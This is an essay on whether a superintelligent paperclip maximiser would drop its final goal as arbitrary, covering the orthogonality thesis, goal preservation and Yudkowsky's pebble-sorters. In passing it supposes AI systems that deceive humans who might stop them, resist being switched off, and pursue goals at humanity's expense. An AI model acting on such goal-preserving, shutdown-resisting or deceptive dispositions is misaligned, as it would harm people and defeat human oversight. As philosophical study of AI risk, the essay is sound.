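# What it means to call a final goal arbitrary

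## The claim that a superintelligence would see through its goal

A common fear about artificial intelligence (AI) is that people might one day build a machine far more intelligent than themselves with a goal unrelated to human welfare, which it would pursue at everyone's expense. In the stock example, the machine wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The argument from arbitrariness is the objection that such an intelligent machine would see that making paperclips is an arbitrary thing to want, and would stop wanting it.

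Calling a final goal "arbitrary" can mean several things, for instance that it is pointless to human beings, that it arose by accident, or that there is no reason in its favour. People who raise the objection rarely say which they mean, although the strength of the objection depends largely on it.

### The paperclip maker

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) describes an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, to calculate the decimals of pi for ever, or to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it could affect. Bostrom thinks an AI with such a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values. The AI that maximises paperclips, here called the paperclip maker, is a superintelligence, meaning that it greatly outperforms humans in practically every field of thought.

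A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because that helps it achieve something else. The paperclip maker also wants steel, electricity, a working factory and its own continued operation, but only as means to make paperclips. If it could get paperclips without steel, it would stop wanting steel. Any capable agent adopts and drops instrumental goals all the time, so the objection is interesting only as a claim about the final goal.

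Economists and computer scientists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the paperclip maker, an outcome's utility is the number of paperclips it contains, so human lives change the utility only if they affect that number. When the paperclip maker is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. For example, a plan with a 90% chance of making 1,000 paperclips and a 10% chance of making none scores 900. A plan with a 50% chance of making 3,000 and a 50% chance of making none scores 1,500, so the paperclip maker prefers it.

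The objection also has to assume that the paperclip maker is a reflecting agent, meaning that it can examine, judge and change its own goals. A thermostat cannot do this, so nobody expects it to reject its temperature setting. The paperclip maker can find the part of its design that makes it want paperclips, consider whether paperclips are a good thing to want, and rewrite that part if it chooses to.

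### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which an agent can apply to any end.

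The words "more or less" allow for odd exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard in practice.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online reference work on AI safety, gives an argument for the thesis. If aliens offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would ask how many paperclips a given plan would produce and which plans would produce a lot, and these are ordinary factual questions. A machine that wanted paperclips without payment would face the same questions, and there is no obvious reason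 it would be worse at answering them.

The same article describes one way the thesis could be false. Perhaps a machine could keep wanting paperclips for their own sake only if a defect in self-knowledge kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and perhaps that defect would also make it less intelligent than a being that makes paperclips for pay. This is very nearly the argument from arbitrariness. Arbital also describes the view directly as the belief that an AI built to make paperclips would "reflect on those goals, reject them as being stupid" and come to value all sapient life.

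Defenders of the orthogonality thesis also use the word "arbitrary", which can mislead readers. When Stuart Armstrong argues in *General purpose intelligence* that superintelligent agents with "essentially arbitrary goals" can exist, he is not criticizing the goals but using "arbitrary" to mean any goals at all, much as a mathematician speaks of an arbitrary number.

### Why people expect the goal to fall

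An everyday argument for the claim comes from hobbies. Someone can collect stamps for years and then decide that it was pointless. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a people who care above all else about sorting pebbles. Some readers have concluded that rational pebble-sorters would likewise come to find sorting silly if they could think of no reason for it that was not itself arbitrary. Others reply that pebble-sorters see no need to justify sorting, so the lack of a justification would not trouble them.

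People do give up hobbies, but it is hard to tell whether the stamp collector gave up a final goal. He may have collected for pleasure or for the company of other collectors, and stopped when collecting no longer provided these. In that case he dropped an instrumental goal, as the paperclip maker would drop a bad supplier of wire. To support the claim, the example would have to be a person who wanted something for its own sake and stopped wanting it because it was arbitrary.

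People do change their final goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who does not much like children but may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. This person does not discover that an earlier goal was arbitrary, so the example supports only the weaker claim that final goals can change.

A broader argument starts from the knowledge the paperclip maker would need to get its way in a world full of people. It would need physics and engineering, and also psychology and a good grasp of human ethics, if only to predict and deceive those who might stop it. It would be strange if a mind that knew all this never questioned its own goal. On this view, reasoning about means is one part of reasoning in general, and a superintelligence is no more likely to lack judgement about ends than to be bad at geometry. Evolution shaped human beings to reproduce,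 and they have used the general intelligence that came with it to question that aim. Many who argue this way are also moral realists (they think that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes), so they see the worthlessness of paperclips as another fact the machine would discover.

Some evidence might link the two kinds of reasoning. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, discusses Peter Railton's hypothesis that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethically relevant features may develop together, so that engineers could not easily remove one without damaging the other. Railton supports this partly with findings about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, a superintelligence with no moral understanding is unlikely but still possible. Dung points out that this is consistent with the letter of the orthogonality thesis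 but goes against its spirit.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make the most careful version of the case. They criticize the standard argument that AI threatens human existence, which they reduce to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the human kind and more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a goal that someone else has supplied. Because the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

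Müller and Cannon argue that general intelligence brings the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves and let the child win, or may break off the game because something else matters more. Even a human whose upbringing had given him the goal of counting sand or making paperclips could, they argue, think it over and change his mind. They ask why a superintelligence could not do the same, and consider four answers: that it could not reflect on its goals, that it could but would not, that it would reflect but never revise them, and that it would revise them but fail to act on the revision. They say all four conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

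Müller and Cannon's best point is that a chess computer that sets out to secure its electricity supply or kill its opponents, as in the usual stories, has already stopped thinking only about chess. They imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who fear it expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not that some things are more important than its winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why its realisations should stop there. "The line seems to be arbitrary," they write, applying the word to the theory of the machine rather than to the machine's goal.

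This is a problem for anyone who pictures the paperclip maker as a brilliant engineer that cannot examine itself, but it does not yet establish that the machine would change its goal. Humans sometimes revise their goals, so reflection can lead at least some intelligent beings to do so. We cannot infer from the human case how often this would happen in a mind built differently, or what would cause it.

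### The argument in three premises

Set out in steps, the argument from arbitrariness is short.

1. The paperclip maker's final goal is arbitrary.
2. A superintelligence that reflects will see this.
3. An agent that sees its final goal as arbitrary will give it up.

So the paperclip maker will give up its final goal.

The argument is valid if "arbitrary" keeps one meaning throughout, since the paperclip maker is by assumption a superintelligence that reflects. It fails if the meaning shifts. Müller and Cannon think the standard argument about AI risk fails in the same way, because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. They mark the two senses with different subscripts to make the shift visible, and subscripts work for "arbitrary" too.

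Write "arbitrary-H" for "pointless by human standards" and "arbitrary-A" for "defective by the agent's own standards". Premise 1 is easy to grant with the human reading, because a universe full of paperclips is no use to anybody. Premise 3 is at least plausible with the other reading, because an agent that finds its goal defective by standards it holds itself has some motive to act. Now put the two together. The goal is arbitrary-H, the machine sees that it is arbitrary-H, and an agent that sees its goal as arbitrary-A will give it up. Nothing follows about the paperclip maker. In ordinary speech both readings hide behind one word, and I suspect—

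though nobody has counted—that much of the argument's appeal comes from this.

The argument's three premises are that the goal is arbitrary, that a reflecting superintelligence would find this out, and that the discovery would change what it pursues. The argument needs a single sense of "arbitrary" that makes all three true, but a sense that makes one premise obviously true may make another obviously false. The way to test the argument is therefore to take one sense at a time and check all three premises against it.

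Premise 2 is less safe than it looks, because even a superintelligence, which is good at noticing things, can notice only what is there. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) distinguishes two things that Müller and Cannon might mean when they ask which thoughts are accessible to a machine. They might mean thoughts whose truth the machine can consider, or thoughts that it can conclude are true. A superintelligence can consider anything that a human can, but its greater intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. In the same way, the paperclip maker will conclude that its goal is arbitrary only if the goal really is arbitrary in the sense at issue, and a human who thinks he sees that it is may be mistaken.

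The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Dung grants that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goal, and might write better ethics papers than any human, but he denies that this gives it a motive to change. The usual reason for denying this is goal preservation, an agent's tendency to keep its final goal because changing it would serve that goal badly. For example, a paperclip maker that came to want something else would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent with a final goal about what its own goals should be.

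Settling premise 3 by definition would be too quick. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maker could not work out that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only the goal of making paperclips until something worthier turned up. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Critics who think that moral truths would move any sufficiently intelligent mind deny that assumption.

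If the argument worked, designers who chose a bad goal could count on the machine's own intelligence to correct it. The machines to worry about would be those intelligent enough to do harm but not intelligent enough to see through their goals. If the argument fails, more intelligence only makes the paperclip maker better at getting paperclips. Arbital therefore treats it as a matter of policy that people can try to build a nice AI and fail, and that the AI will not then decide to be nice.

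Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that the paperclip maker would give up paperclips, which is less than its supporters hope for. The three premises don't establish what the machine would want afterwards, or whether it would want anything. They are also not limited to bad goals. Suppose the designers had succeeded in building a machine whose final goal was human welfare. If that goal is arbitrary in the same sense as paperclips, the machine will see this too and drop it. Anyone who relies on the argument for safety therefore needs a sense of "arbitrary" that fits paperclips but not human welfare.

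## What the word "arbitrary" says

In 2008 Yudkowsky, who wrote the parable of the pebble-sorters, tried to explain "arbitrary" without using the word or any synonym for it. Most definitions rely on synonyms. A dictionary may define "arbitrary" as based on whim rather than principle, but someone unsure whether making paperclips is arbitrary will be just as unsure whether it has a principle behind it. Yudkowsky asked whether a rock, a leaf, or the act of dragging a child off a railway track is arbitrary, and what could make one thing arbitrary and another not in a universe where particles only do what they do.

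His answer describes what happens in the person who uses the word. A thought feels arbitrary when we expect that kind of thought to come with a justification and find none in our minds. Rocks don't feel arbitrary because we never expected them to come with a justification.

### The odds of life on Mars

If someone said the probability of finding life on Mars was 6.203 × 10⁻²³, Yudkowsky would reply that this sounds like a rather arbitrary number. He would not say that to someone who put the probability at "less than 1%".

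The two claims are compatible. The first number is far below 1%, so anyone who believes the precise claim must also believe the vague one. But the precise claim rules out far more. Its four significant digits place the probability between 6.2025 × 10⁻²³ and 6.2035 × 10⁻²³, a range 10⁻²⁶ wide, while "less than 1%" allows a range 10²⁴ times wider. To justify the narrow range, a speaker would need to know an extraordinary amount about how life begins and about the history of Mars. The listener has heard none of this and can't imagine what it would be, but can easily imagine support for the vague claim, such as that Mars is cold and dry and no probe has found a living thing there.

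We therefore expect more justification for a precise claim but are less likely to think of any. A listener could still challenge the vague claim by asking why the speaker said 1% and not 2%. The natural reply is that 1% is a round number and the exact figure doesn't matter, which means the choice didn't need a justification.

Something can feel arbitrary when it isn't. An astrobiologist might get exactly 6.203 × 10⁻²³ from a good model, and a listener who had never heard of the model would still feel that she had made the number up. People also make the opposite mistake when they grow up with a custom and never notice that it lacks the justification it should have. For everyday purposes, Yudkowsky was willing to infer "this is arbitrary" from "this feels arbitrary". That inference is harder to justify in the argument about the paperclip maker, which depends on the goal being arbitrary and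 not merely seeming so to humans.

### Arbitrary relative to a standard

To get from the feeling to a property of the thing itself, we have to say what requires the justification and what would count as one. A standard is a rule or preference that settles both. It might be a law, the norms of a science, or one person's tastes. Then X is arbitrary relative to a standard S if

1. S requires a justification for X, and
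2. nothing that S accepts as a justification for X is available.

"Available" here means that someone could in principle produce the justification, even if no one present has thought of it. The astrobiologist's number is not arbitrary by the standards of science, however odd it sounds.

A choice is arbitrary only if it needs a justification and lacks one, so a charge of arbitrariness can fail in two ways. Someone who likes vanilla ice cream best may have no justification for it, but by the standard most people apply to tastes, she doesn't need one. A doctor's instruction to take a tablet at six in the morning, before eating, does need a justification, and it stops looking arbitrary when she explains that food keeps the body from absorbing the drug. People often confuse these two replies and invent reasons for a taste when they could say it needs none. The pebble-sorters' defenders avoid this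 mistake when they point out that pebble-sorters see no need to justify sorting.

The same thing can be arbitrary by one standard and not by another. A shopkeeper may give a discount to customers in red hats because it amuses him, and few people would think he owes anyone an explanation. A tax office that gave the same discount would owe one. The Swiss constitution prohibits arbitrary government action, and the United States Supreme Court has overturned laws for having no rational basis, but neither rule covers such a discount in a private shop.

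It also matters what is being called arbitrary. Suppose a judge decides a case by tossing a coin and happens to reach the verdict that the evidence supports. The verdict is not arbitrary by the standards of the law, because a justification for it exists, but the judge's way of reaching it is arbitrary. Similarly, an agent's final goal is distinct from how the agent came to have it, and a complaint about one may not apply to the other.

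Under the definition, what counts as a justification depends on the standard. Yudkowsky was more specific, saying that a mind treats one thing as a justification for another when taking in the first would make it accept the second or hold it more strongly. This applies to both beliefs and goals, with strength meaning confidence for beliefs and desire for goals. His account may be roughly right about how minds work, but it seems too broad as an account of good justifications. An advertising jingle can make someone want a fizzy drink, but hardly anybody would call the jingle a justification for wanting it. Yudkowsky concedes that his account may not satisfy someone asking what is morally right.

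He also concludes that a human and a mind with a different structure don't really disagree when they apply their own versions of the label "arbitrary" to different things, because only one of these versions is what a human speaker means by the word. He is right that such judgments can be compatible, since something can be arbitrary by the law's standard but not by the shopkeeper's. But two people who agree on what each standard implies may still disagree about which standard ought to govern the case.

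### Random, contingent, trivial, wrong

During the oil crisis of 1973, American drivers with odd-numbered plates could buy petrol only on odd-numbered days, and those with even-numbered plates only on even-numbered days. The rule wasn't random, since anyone who knew the date and the plate could work out who would get petrol. But it was arbitrary by any standard based on need, because a number plate has nothing to do with how badly a driver needs to travel. If the standard was only shorter queues, the rule was sensible, because it kept about half the cars away each day and an attendant could check it at a glance.

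Things can also be random without being arbitrary. Researchers testing a drug assign patients to the drug or a placebo by chance, and they have an excellent reason to do so, because if doctors chose who got the drug, they might give it to the healthier patients and spoil the comparison. The design of the trial requires that nobody have a reason for putting a particular patient in one group rather than the other.

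Something is contingent if it could have been otherwise. British drivers keep to the left, but the rule could have been to keep right, as it is in most countries. A British driver still has a very good reason to keep left, namely that everyone else does. So a rule or a goal isn't arbitrary just because it could have been different. A decision can also be arbitrary without being contingent. If physics had fixed every event in advance, a judge who decided a case by tossing a coin couldn't have done otherwise, but he would still have decided it arbitrarily.

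An arbitrary decision can be important. A diplomat who draws a border with a ruler may change the lives of millions, and the line may have no justification that the people living along it would accept. A trivial decision can also have a good reason behind it, as when a shopper takes the cheaper of two otherwise identical tins of soup.

People tend to confuse "arbitrary" with "wrong". An article on President Carter's tax proposals in *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1977), a special issue of *Social Research*, describes critics who regard parts of the existing tax code as arbitrary and capricious, therefore irrational, and therefore unjust. Each of these inferences needs an argument. A student's arbitrary guess on an exam may be right, and a careful scientist with a faulty thermometer may be fully justified in giving a false answer. Likewise, a goal can be terrible for everybody else without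 being arbitrary by the standard of the agent that has it. Saying that a world full of paperclips would be a catastrophe is a serious objection to the goal of making them, but it is a different objection from calling the goal arbitrary.

### Picking and choosing

The same issue of the journal carried "Picking and Choosing", a paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. They say that people choose when their preference determines which option they take, and pick when they are indifferent between the options but take one anyway, like a shopper facing a row of identical soup tins. In a later essay, "Opting", Ullmann-Margalit illustrates the conditions for picking with a bowl of sweets. You believe the sweets are identical, you may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. She adds that picking need not be trivial, because it is defined by the reasons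 on each side being equal, however weighty they are.

Two tins are never identical, but a buyer can still pick between them. Richard Pettigrew, reviewing *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's papers, explains that picking is common because the differences between goods are often irrelevant to their value or unknown to the buyer. Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, thinks that people may pick even in the voting booth, and that it sometimes makes sense for government officials to pick.

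Some philosophers have found this hard to accept. In the example of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to go to one before the other. The medieval thinker al-Ghazali imagined a man who wants to eat one of two equally tempting dates, and concluded that people must be able to choose one of two similar things. Leibniz denied that anyone could choose between truly indifferent options, because he believed that everything must have a sufficient reason. He supposed that perceptions too faint to notice always incline us toward one option.

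Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, considers whether more information could always break the tie. An experimenter could tell the shopper each tin's weight to as many decimal places as she liked. But the tie would return if the tins matched exactly or the shopper stopped caring about the difference. Champagne doubts that having no preference between identical tins is a failure of reason.

The definition helps explain why it isn't. The shopper has a justification for taking a tin, since she wants soup, but by her own standard she doesn't need one for taking this tin rather than the one beside it. Leibniz's standard requires a reason for everything, so if no hidden perception inclined her toward the left-hand tin, her taking it would be arbitrary relative to his standard but not relative to hers.

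A shopper may also adopt a policy of always taking the left-hand tin. Pettigrew points out that she has this policy because she is indifferent between the tins, so an observer who concluded that she preferred left-hand tins would be mistaken. The policy is justified because it saves her from dithering, although always taking the right-hand tin would have worked equally well.

Having no deciding reason does not always make it acceptable to pick. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) contrasts a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, where picking seems entirely appropriate, with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student choosing between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better, but he did not find them equal either. One sign of this is that an extra weekend's leave from the army would hardly settle the matter for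 him, whereas a penny off one of the soup tins would settle it for the shopper. Most people feel that the student shouldn't toss a coin and ought to keep deliberating. In both cases the person lacks a deciding reason, but we think only the student needs one, which is why the definition includes its first condition.

On the strict account, an agent can pick only if it already wants something, so it cannot have picked its first final goal. Someone who picks a sweet from the bowl already prefers having one to having none, and an agent with no goals would have no such preference. Nor is the paperclip maker indifferent between paperclips and staples, since it would melt down every staple on Earth to get paperclips. Its designers may have picked paperclips from a list of equally good test products, but then they did the picking, not the machine. This account is hard to square with Ullmann-Margalit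 and Morgenbesser's suggestion that picking may underlie what we are "at the core of our being", which sounds as though people might pick their deepest goals.

### Any goal you like

In the phrase "essentially arbitrary goals" in *General purpose intelligence*, "arbitrary" just means "any", so the definition does not apply. Armstrong still excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He then points out that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must claim that there is some particular goal G that no efficient agent in the real world could have. It would follow that even a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to design an efficient agent with goal G.

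A mathematician who says "double an arbitrary whole number and the result is even" means that the rule holds for every whole number. The word "arbitrary" doesn't distinguish some whole numbers from others. In the same way, Armstrong's "arbitrary goals" include curing every disease as much as making paperclips.

The two uses are easy to confuse, and an argument that switches between them is invalid. For example, someone might argue that a superintelligence could have an arbitrary goal, according to the orthogonality thesis, that an arbitrary goal has no justification, and that a superintelligence would surely notice this. The first step uses "arbitrary" to mean "any", while the second uses it as a criticism.

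### Whether the word needs a standard

The best objection to the definition is that it complicates a simple idea. When people call the paperclip maker's goal arbitrary, they may mean only that there is no reason for it, not that there is no reason according to a particular standard. They might be annoyed to hear that the goal is arbitrary relative to one standard and fine relative to another.

People do use the word purely descriptively. A shopper who says "I just took one arbitrarily" means that she had no reason to take that tin rather than the one next to it. She doesn't hold a standard like Leibniz's, which requires a justification for everything, and she isn't criticizing herself by it. Reading such a standard into her remark to make it fit the definition would misrepresent her, so the definition can't cover this use.

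However, the descriptive use is too weak for the argument from arbitrariness. The shopper knows she had no reason to take the left-hand tin, but she does not put it back. If "the goal is arbitrary" means only that no reason supports it, the paperclip maker could agree and keep making paperclips. To give it a motive to stop, the argument's proponent must also claim that the goal needs a reason, and then we can ask what standard requires one.

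A moral realist answers that the goal needs a stance-independent reason, one that holds whatever anyone wants, feels or believes, and that it needs one whether or not any agent cares. The definition can cover part of this view, since we can describe a standard that requires stance-independent reasons for final goals and ask whether paperclips meet it. But it can't express the realist's further claim that this standard is the correct one, with an authority over the paperclip maker that the machine's own preferences lack. A realist would therefore object to listing it beside the shopkeeper's tastes as one standard among others.

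Yudkowsky rejects the further claim. He thinks there is no pure essence of justification that would persuade every possible mind, and that people can only use their own idea of justification to judge whether that idea is justified. The definition does not depend on his being right. It is compatible with one standard being the correct one, but it does not identify which, so a realist who accepts the definition still has to argue for the authority of stance-independent reasons.

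People who criticize a final goal as arbitrary may have any of several standards in mind, and each supports a different complaint about the goal of making paperclips.

| Sense of "arbitrary" | What the standard requires | The complaint about paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Pointless by human standards | A benefit that human beings would recognise | Nobody has any use for a universe full of them |
| Drawn along lines that mark no real difference | A relevant difference between what the goal includes and what it leaves out | Staples hold paper together too |
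| Complicated | A short exact description, or a reason for the extra detail | An exact definition of "paperclip" may be long |
| Unsupported by any reason | A stance-independent reason | Nothing makes paperclips worth wanting for their own sake |
| Accidental in origin | A connection between what caused the goal and its being correct | The machine wants them only because of a programmer's whim or mistake |
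| Defective by the agent's own standards | Whatever the agent itself requires of its goals | The machine would prefer to have a different kind of goal |

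## Arbitrary by human standards

People who call the paperclip maker's goal arbitrary often mean that it is pointless by human standards. Yudkowsky's parable of the pebble-sorters is a good test of this complaint, because the pebble-sorters would find human goals as pointless as we find theirs.

### The pebble-sorters

The people in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* believe that the meaning of life is to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. They eat, mate and work only so they can keep sorting. They judge heaps by intuition and can't say what makes one correct, but a reader can work out that a heap is correct if its number of pebbles is prime. Nobody could divide such a heap into smaller equal heaps of more than one pebble each.

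The pebble-sorters easily judge small heaps, such as 23 or 29, but make mistakes about larger ones. Three thousand years ago a leader called Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Educated pebble-sorters took centuries to feel sure that 91 was wrong (it is 7 × 13). Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, which persuaded even the losing side. The reader can see why, since 19 × 103 = 1,957.

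The pebble-sorters argue about heaps, change their minds and make what looks like moral progress. But their arguments always end in something they find obvious. If you asked one of them why she was splitting a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, she would say that 19 is correct and 38 isn't. She would have no further reason to give, and wouldn't see why you wanted one.

The pebble-sorters have their own version of the argument from arbitrariness. They are about to build AI, and a group called the Heap Relativists warns that it might prefer heaps of 8. Most pebble-sorters find this too absurd to discuss. They argue that if Biko had built a self-improving machine whose utility function was to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, the machine would surely see, once it was intelligent enough, that this was incorrect, and would rewrite the function to favour 101 or 103. As evidence, they point out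 that their nearest animal relatives build heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9, that fish build no heaps at all, and that richer and better-educated civilisations have come to agree about heaps that their ancestors disputed.

The evidence is sound, but it doesn't support their conclusion. Intelligent pebble-sorters build better heaps because they already want correct heaps, and intelligence helps them find out which heaps are correct. Biko's machine wants heaps of 91, so more intelligence would help it make heaps of 91. Similarly, human societies have become kinder as they became more intelligent, but their members already cared about one another to some extent, so this doesn't show that machines would become kinder too.

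One reader of the parable replied that a superintelligence would easily notice that the pebble-sorters were talking about prime numbers, and would never make a heap of 8 if they told it to make "correct" heaps. This is true of a machine with that instruction, but Biko's machine has a different one. It too would discover the rule that its makers could never put into words. It would know that 91 is 7 × 13 and could predict that the pebble-sorters would one day scatter the heap, but it would still build another heap of 91.

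### Two standards and no disagreement

In August 2008 Yudkowsky returned to the pebble-sorters to ask whether human morality is arbitrary. Humans who watched someone sorting pebbles into prime heaps would expect a reason and not find one, so the sorting is arbitrary in his sense of the word. The pebble-sorters judge by a different standard, and Yudkowsky marks their judgments with the prefix "p-". Splitting a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 is not p-arbitrary, because the p-correctness of 19 is enough to p-justify it. Music is p-pointless because it doesn't help sort pebbles. A galaxy of people enjoying themselves without sorting any pebbles would be entirely p-arbitrary.

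These judgments don't conflict, because they answer different questions. A human who has checked that music produces no heaps can agree that it is p-arbitrary, and a pebble-sorter who learned English could agree that sorting is arbitrary in the human sense. Neither would be mistaken, and neither would have learned anything that would make them stop making music or sorting pebbles.

An example from Yudkowsky suggests that looking for a higher standard won't help decide between the two. Five people find a pie in the woods, and one of them, Dennis, insists that it would be fair for him to have all of it. The others can answer that equal shares are fair. If Dennis then demands to be the one who decides how they decide, they can answer that this isn't fair either, and so on at every further level. They don't have to give in just because he will never agree, since "fair" means something more definite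 than "whatever everyone can be persuaded to call fair".

Someone who asks whether to follow human morality or pebble-sorting morality must use some standard to answer. A person using the human standard will choose human morality, and a pebble-sorter using the pebble-sorters' standard will choose pebble-sorting morality. If they then ask which standard to use for choosing a standard, each will reach the same answer as before.

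### Knowing a standard and caring about it

If "arbitrary" means pointless by human standards, the first premise of the argument from arbitrariness is true. Few people would hesitate to call a universe filled with paperclips pointless, even though humans disagree about what is worthwhile. For example, one reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay said he would give up humour, music and art for better odds of surviving as a conscious being.

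The second premise is also true. A superintelligence could predict exactly which projects people would find pointless and what they would say about them.

The third premise would then be that an agent will give up its goal if it sees that the goal is pointless to humans. This assumes that the agent cares about the human standard. A mathematician could tell better than any pebble-sorter which heaps are p-correct, and could see that playing the piano is p-pointless, but it would be very strange if she sold her piano for that reason. She understands the pebble-sorters' standard but doesn't care about it, and the paperclip maker could have the same attitude to ours.

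Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book replaces the pebble-sorters with birdlike aliens who evolved to feel that a nest should hold a prime number of stones. Two of these aliens continue their conversation in *Orthogonality*, on the book's website.

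The boy bird worries that if aliens elsewhere don't care about stones, correct nests must be arbitrary. The girl bird says this depends on what he means by "arbitrary". He can't change his favourite flavour of bird seed at will, so his preference isn't arbitrary in the sense of being a whim, but he also couldn't argue an alien into sharing it. She compares correct nests to humour. Meeting an alien without a sense of humour wouldn't prove that no joke is funny. Good jokes have some complicated property that delights birds, and the alien could learn to work out which jokes have it, though it wouldn't be delighted by them.

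The boy bird's best argument is that aliens who could travel between the stars could put the right number of stones in every nest for a tiny fraction of their wealth, so they would only need to care very slightly. The girl bird answers that they wouldn't care about correct nests at all. They might want to acquire new goals, but she sees no reason why they would pick this one, since they would choose goals that suited the purposes they already had.

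The same web page describes a machine that makes tiny titanium cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that, once it was intelligent enough, it could do brilliantly in a written ethics exam and would be better than humans at working out which action is most moral. But it chooses the action it expects to lead to the most cubes. Its answers to moral questions would affect its plans only if they helped it predict what people would do.

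A machine whose final goal is arbitrary by human standards can fully understand that humans judge it so and still pursue the goal. It doesn't need the defect in self-knowledge that Arbital describes as a possible threat to the orthogonality thesis.

A machine could care about that verdict. If it wanted paperclips and also wanted people to think its work worthwhile, it would have to weigh the two, and it might make far fewer paperclips. But the second goal would have to come from its builders or from some accident of its construction. The machine wouldn't acquire it just by finding out what people think.

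### Imagining the goal from the inside

The third premise can still feel obvious, probably because people imagine having the goal alongside their ordinary human motives. A man who pictures himself making paperclips in a factory imagines getting bored, missing his friends and wondering what the paperclips are for, so he concludes that any intelligent being would stop.

He has changed only what he is trying to produce. He has kept his boredom, his loneliness and his wish to do something that matters to other people, and these make him stop. The description of the paperclip maker includes none of them.

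Even humans sometimes keep pursuing a goal that bores them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that someone who badly needed to sell titanium cubes to feed a family would keep at it even though cubes are dull. They would stop only if they found another way to earn the money. This person continues despite being bored, whereas the cube-making machine may not feel boredom at all.

The mistake is easier to see when a pebble-sorter makes it about humans. Trying to picture human life, she sees herself at a concert, sitting for two hours among hundreds of people while nobody sorts anything. This strikes her as a terrible waste, and she feels sure that any intelligent human would eventually realise they had been missing out by not sorting pebbles.

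You can predict other humans' reactions fairly well by imagining yourself in their place, because they share most of your reactions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it can make sense to tell another person that he values the wrong things. Humans have preferences about their preferences, and share enough of these that an argument may move someone in a way he never expected. But whether the same argument would move a machine depends on how the machine works, and you can't learn that by imagining yourself in its place.

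### The charge of relativism

Several readers of the 2008 essay thought that Yudkowsky's argument committed him to moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person. A commenter called Roko pointed out that the essay reads just as well if you swap the human terms and the pebble-sorters' terms throughout. Another commenter, komponisto, objected that the whole point of morality is to arbitrate between groups with different interests. Komponisto argued that if humans and pebble-sorters each pursue their own interests, the winner will be whoever has the bigger guns or builds AI first. Komponisto agreed that this is our situation, but wanted Yudkowsky to be honest about what it implies.

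Yudkowsky denied that he was a relativist "even in the slightest". He wrote that he chose the human perspective "not because it is the human one, but because it is right". On his view, the word "good" refers to one particular standard, and whether something meets it is potentially as objective as whether a number is prime. We can apply this standard to pebble-sorters too, although they won't apply it to themselves. If a drug made everyone enjoy cruelty, cruelty would still be wrong, even though nobody would mind it. The title of an essay he published later that month, "No License To Be Human", fits this position. Someone who pulls a child off a railway track does it for the child's sake, without first checking whether humans approve.

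A commenter called Nominull defended Yudkowsky against critics who call him a relativist about morality because he realises that pebble-sorters may care about primes rather than morality. Nominull said that nobody calls him a relativist about primes for realising that humans may care about morality instead.

Yvain, another commenter, was not convinced, and gave an example from physics. Five years might pass on Earth while one passes on a fast spaceship, and both figures are correct in their own frames of reference. If we decided that "time" means time on Earth, the crew would be wrong to say that one year had passed, and should say that one "s-year" had passed. But time would be no less relative, because we would only have built our own frame of reference into the word. Yvain complained that by this method nobody could be a relativist about anything, and suggested replacing "right" with "h-right",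 for "right by human standards". Saying that we should choose the human perspective because it is h-right sounds much less convincing than saying that we should choose it because it is right.

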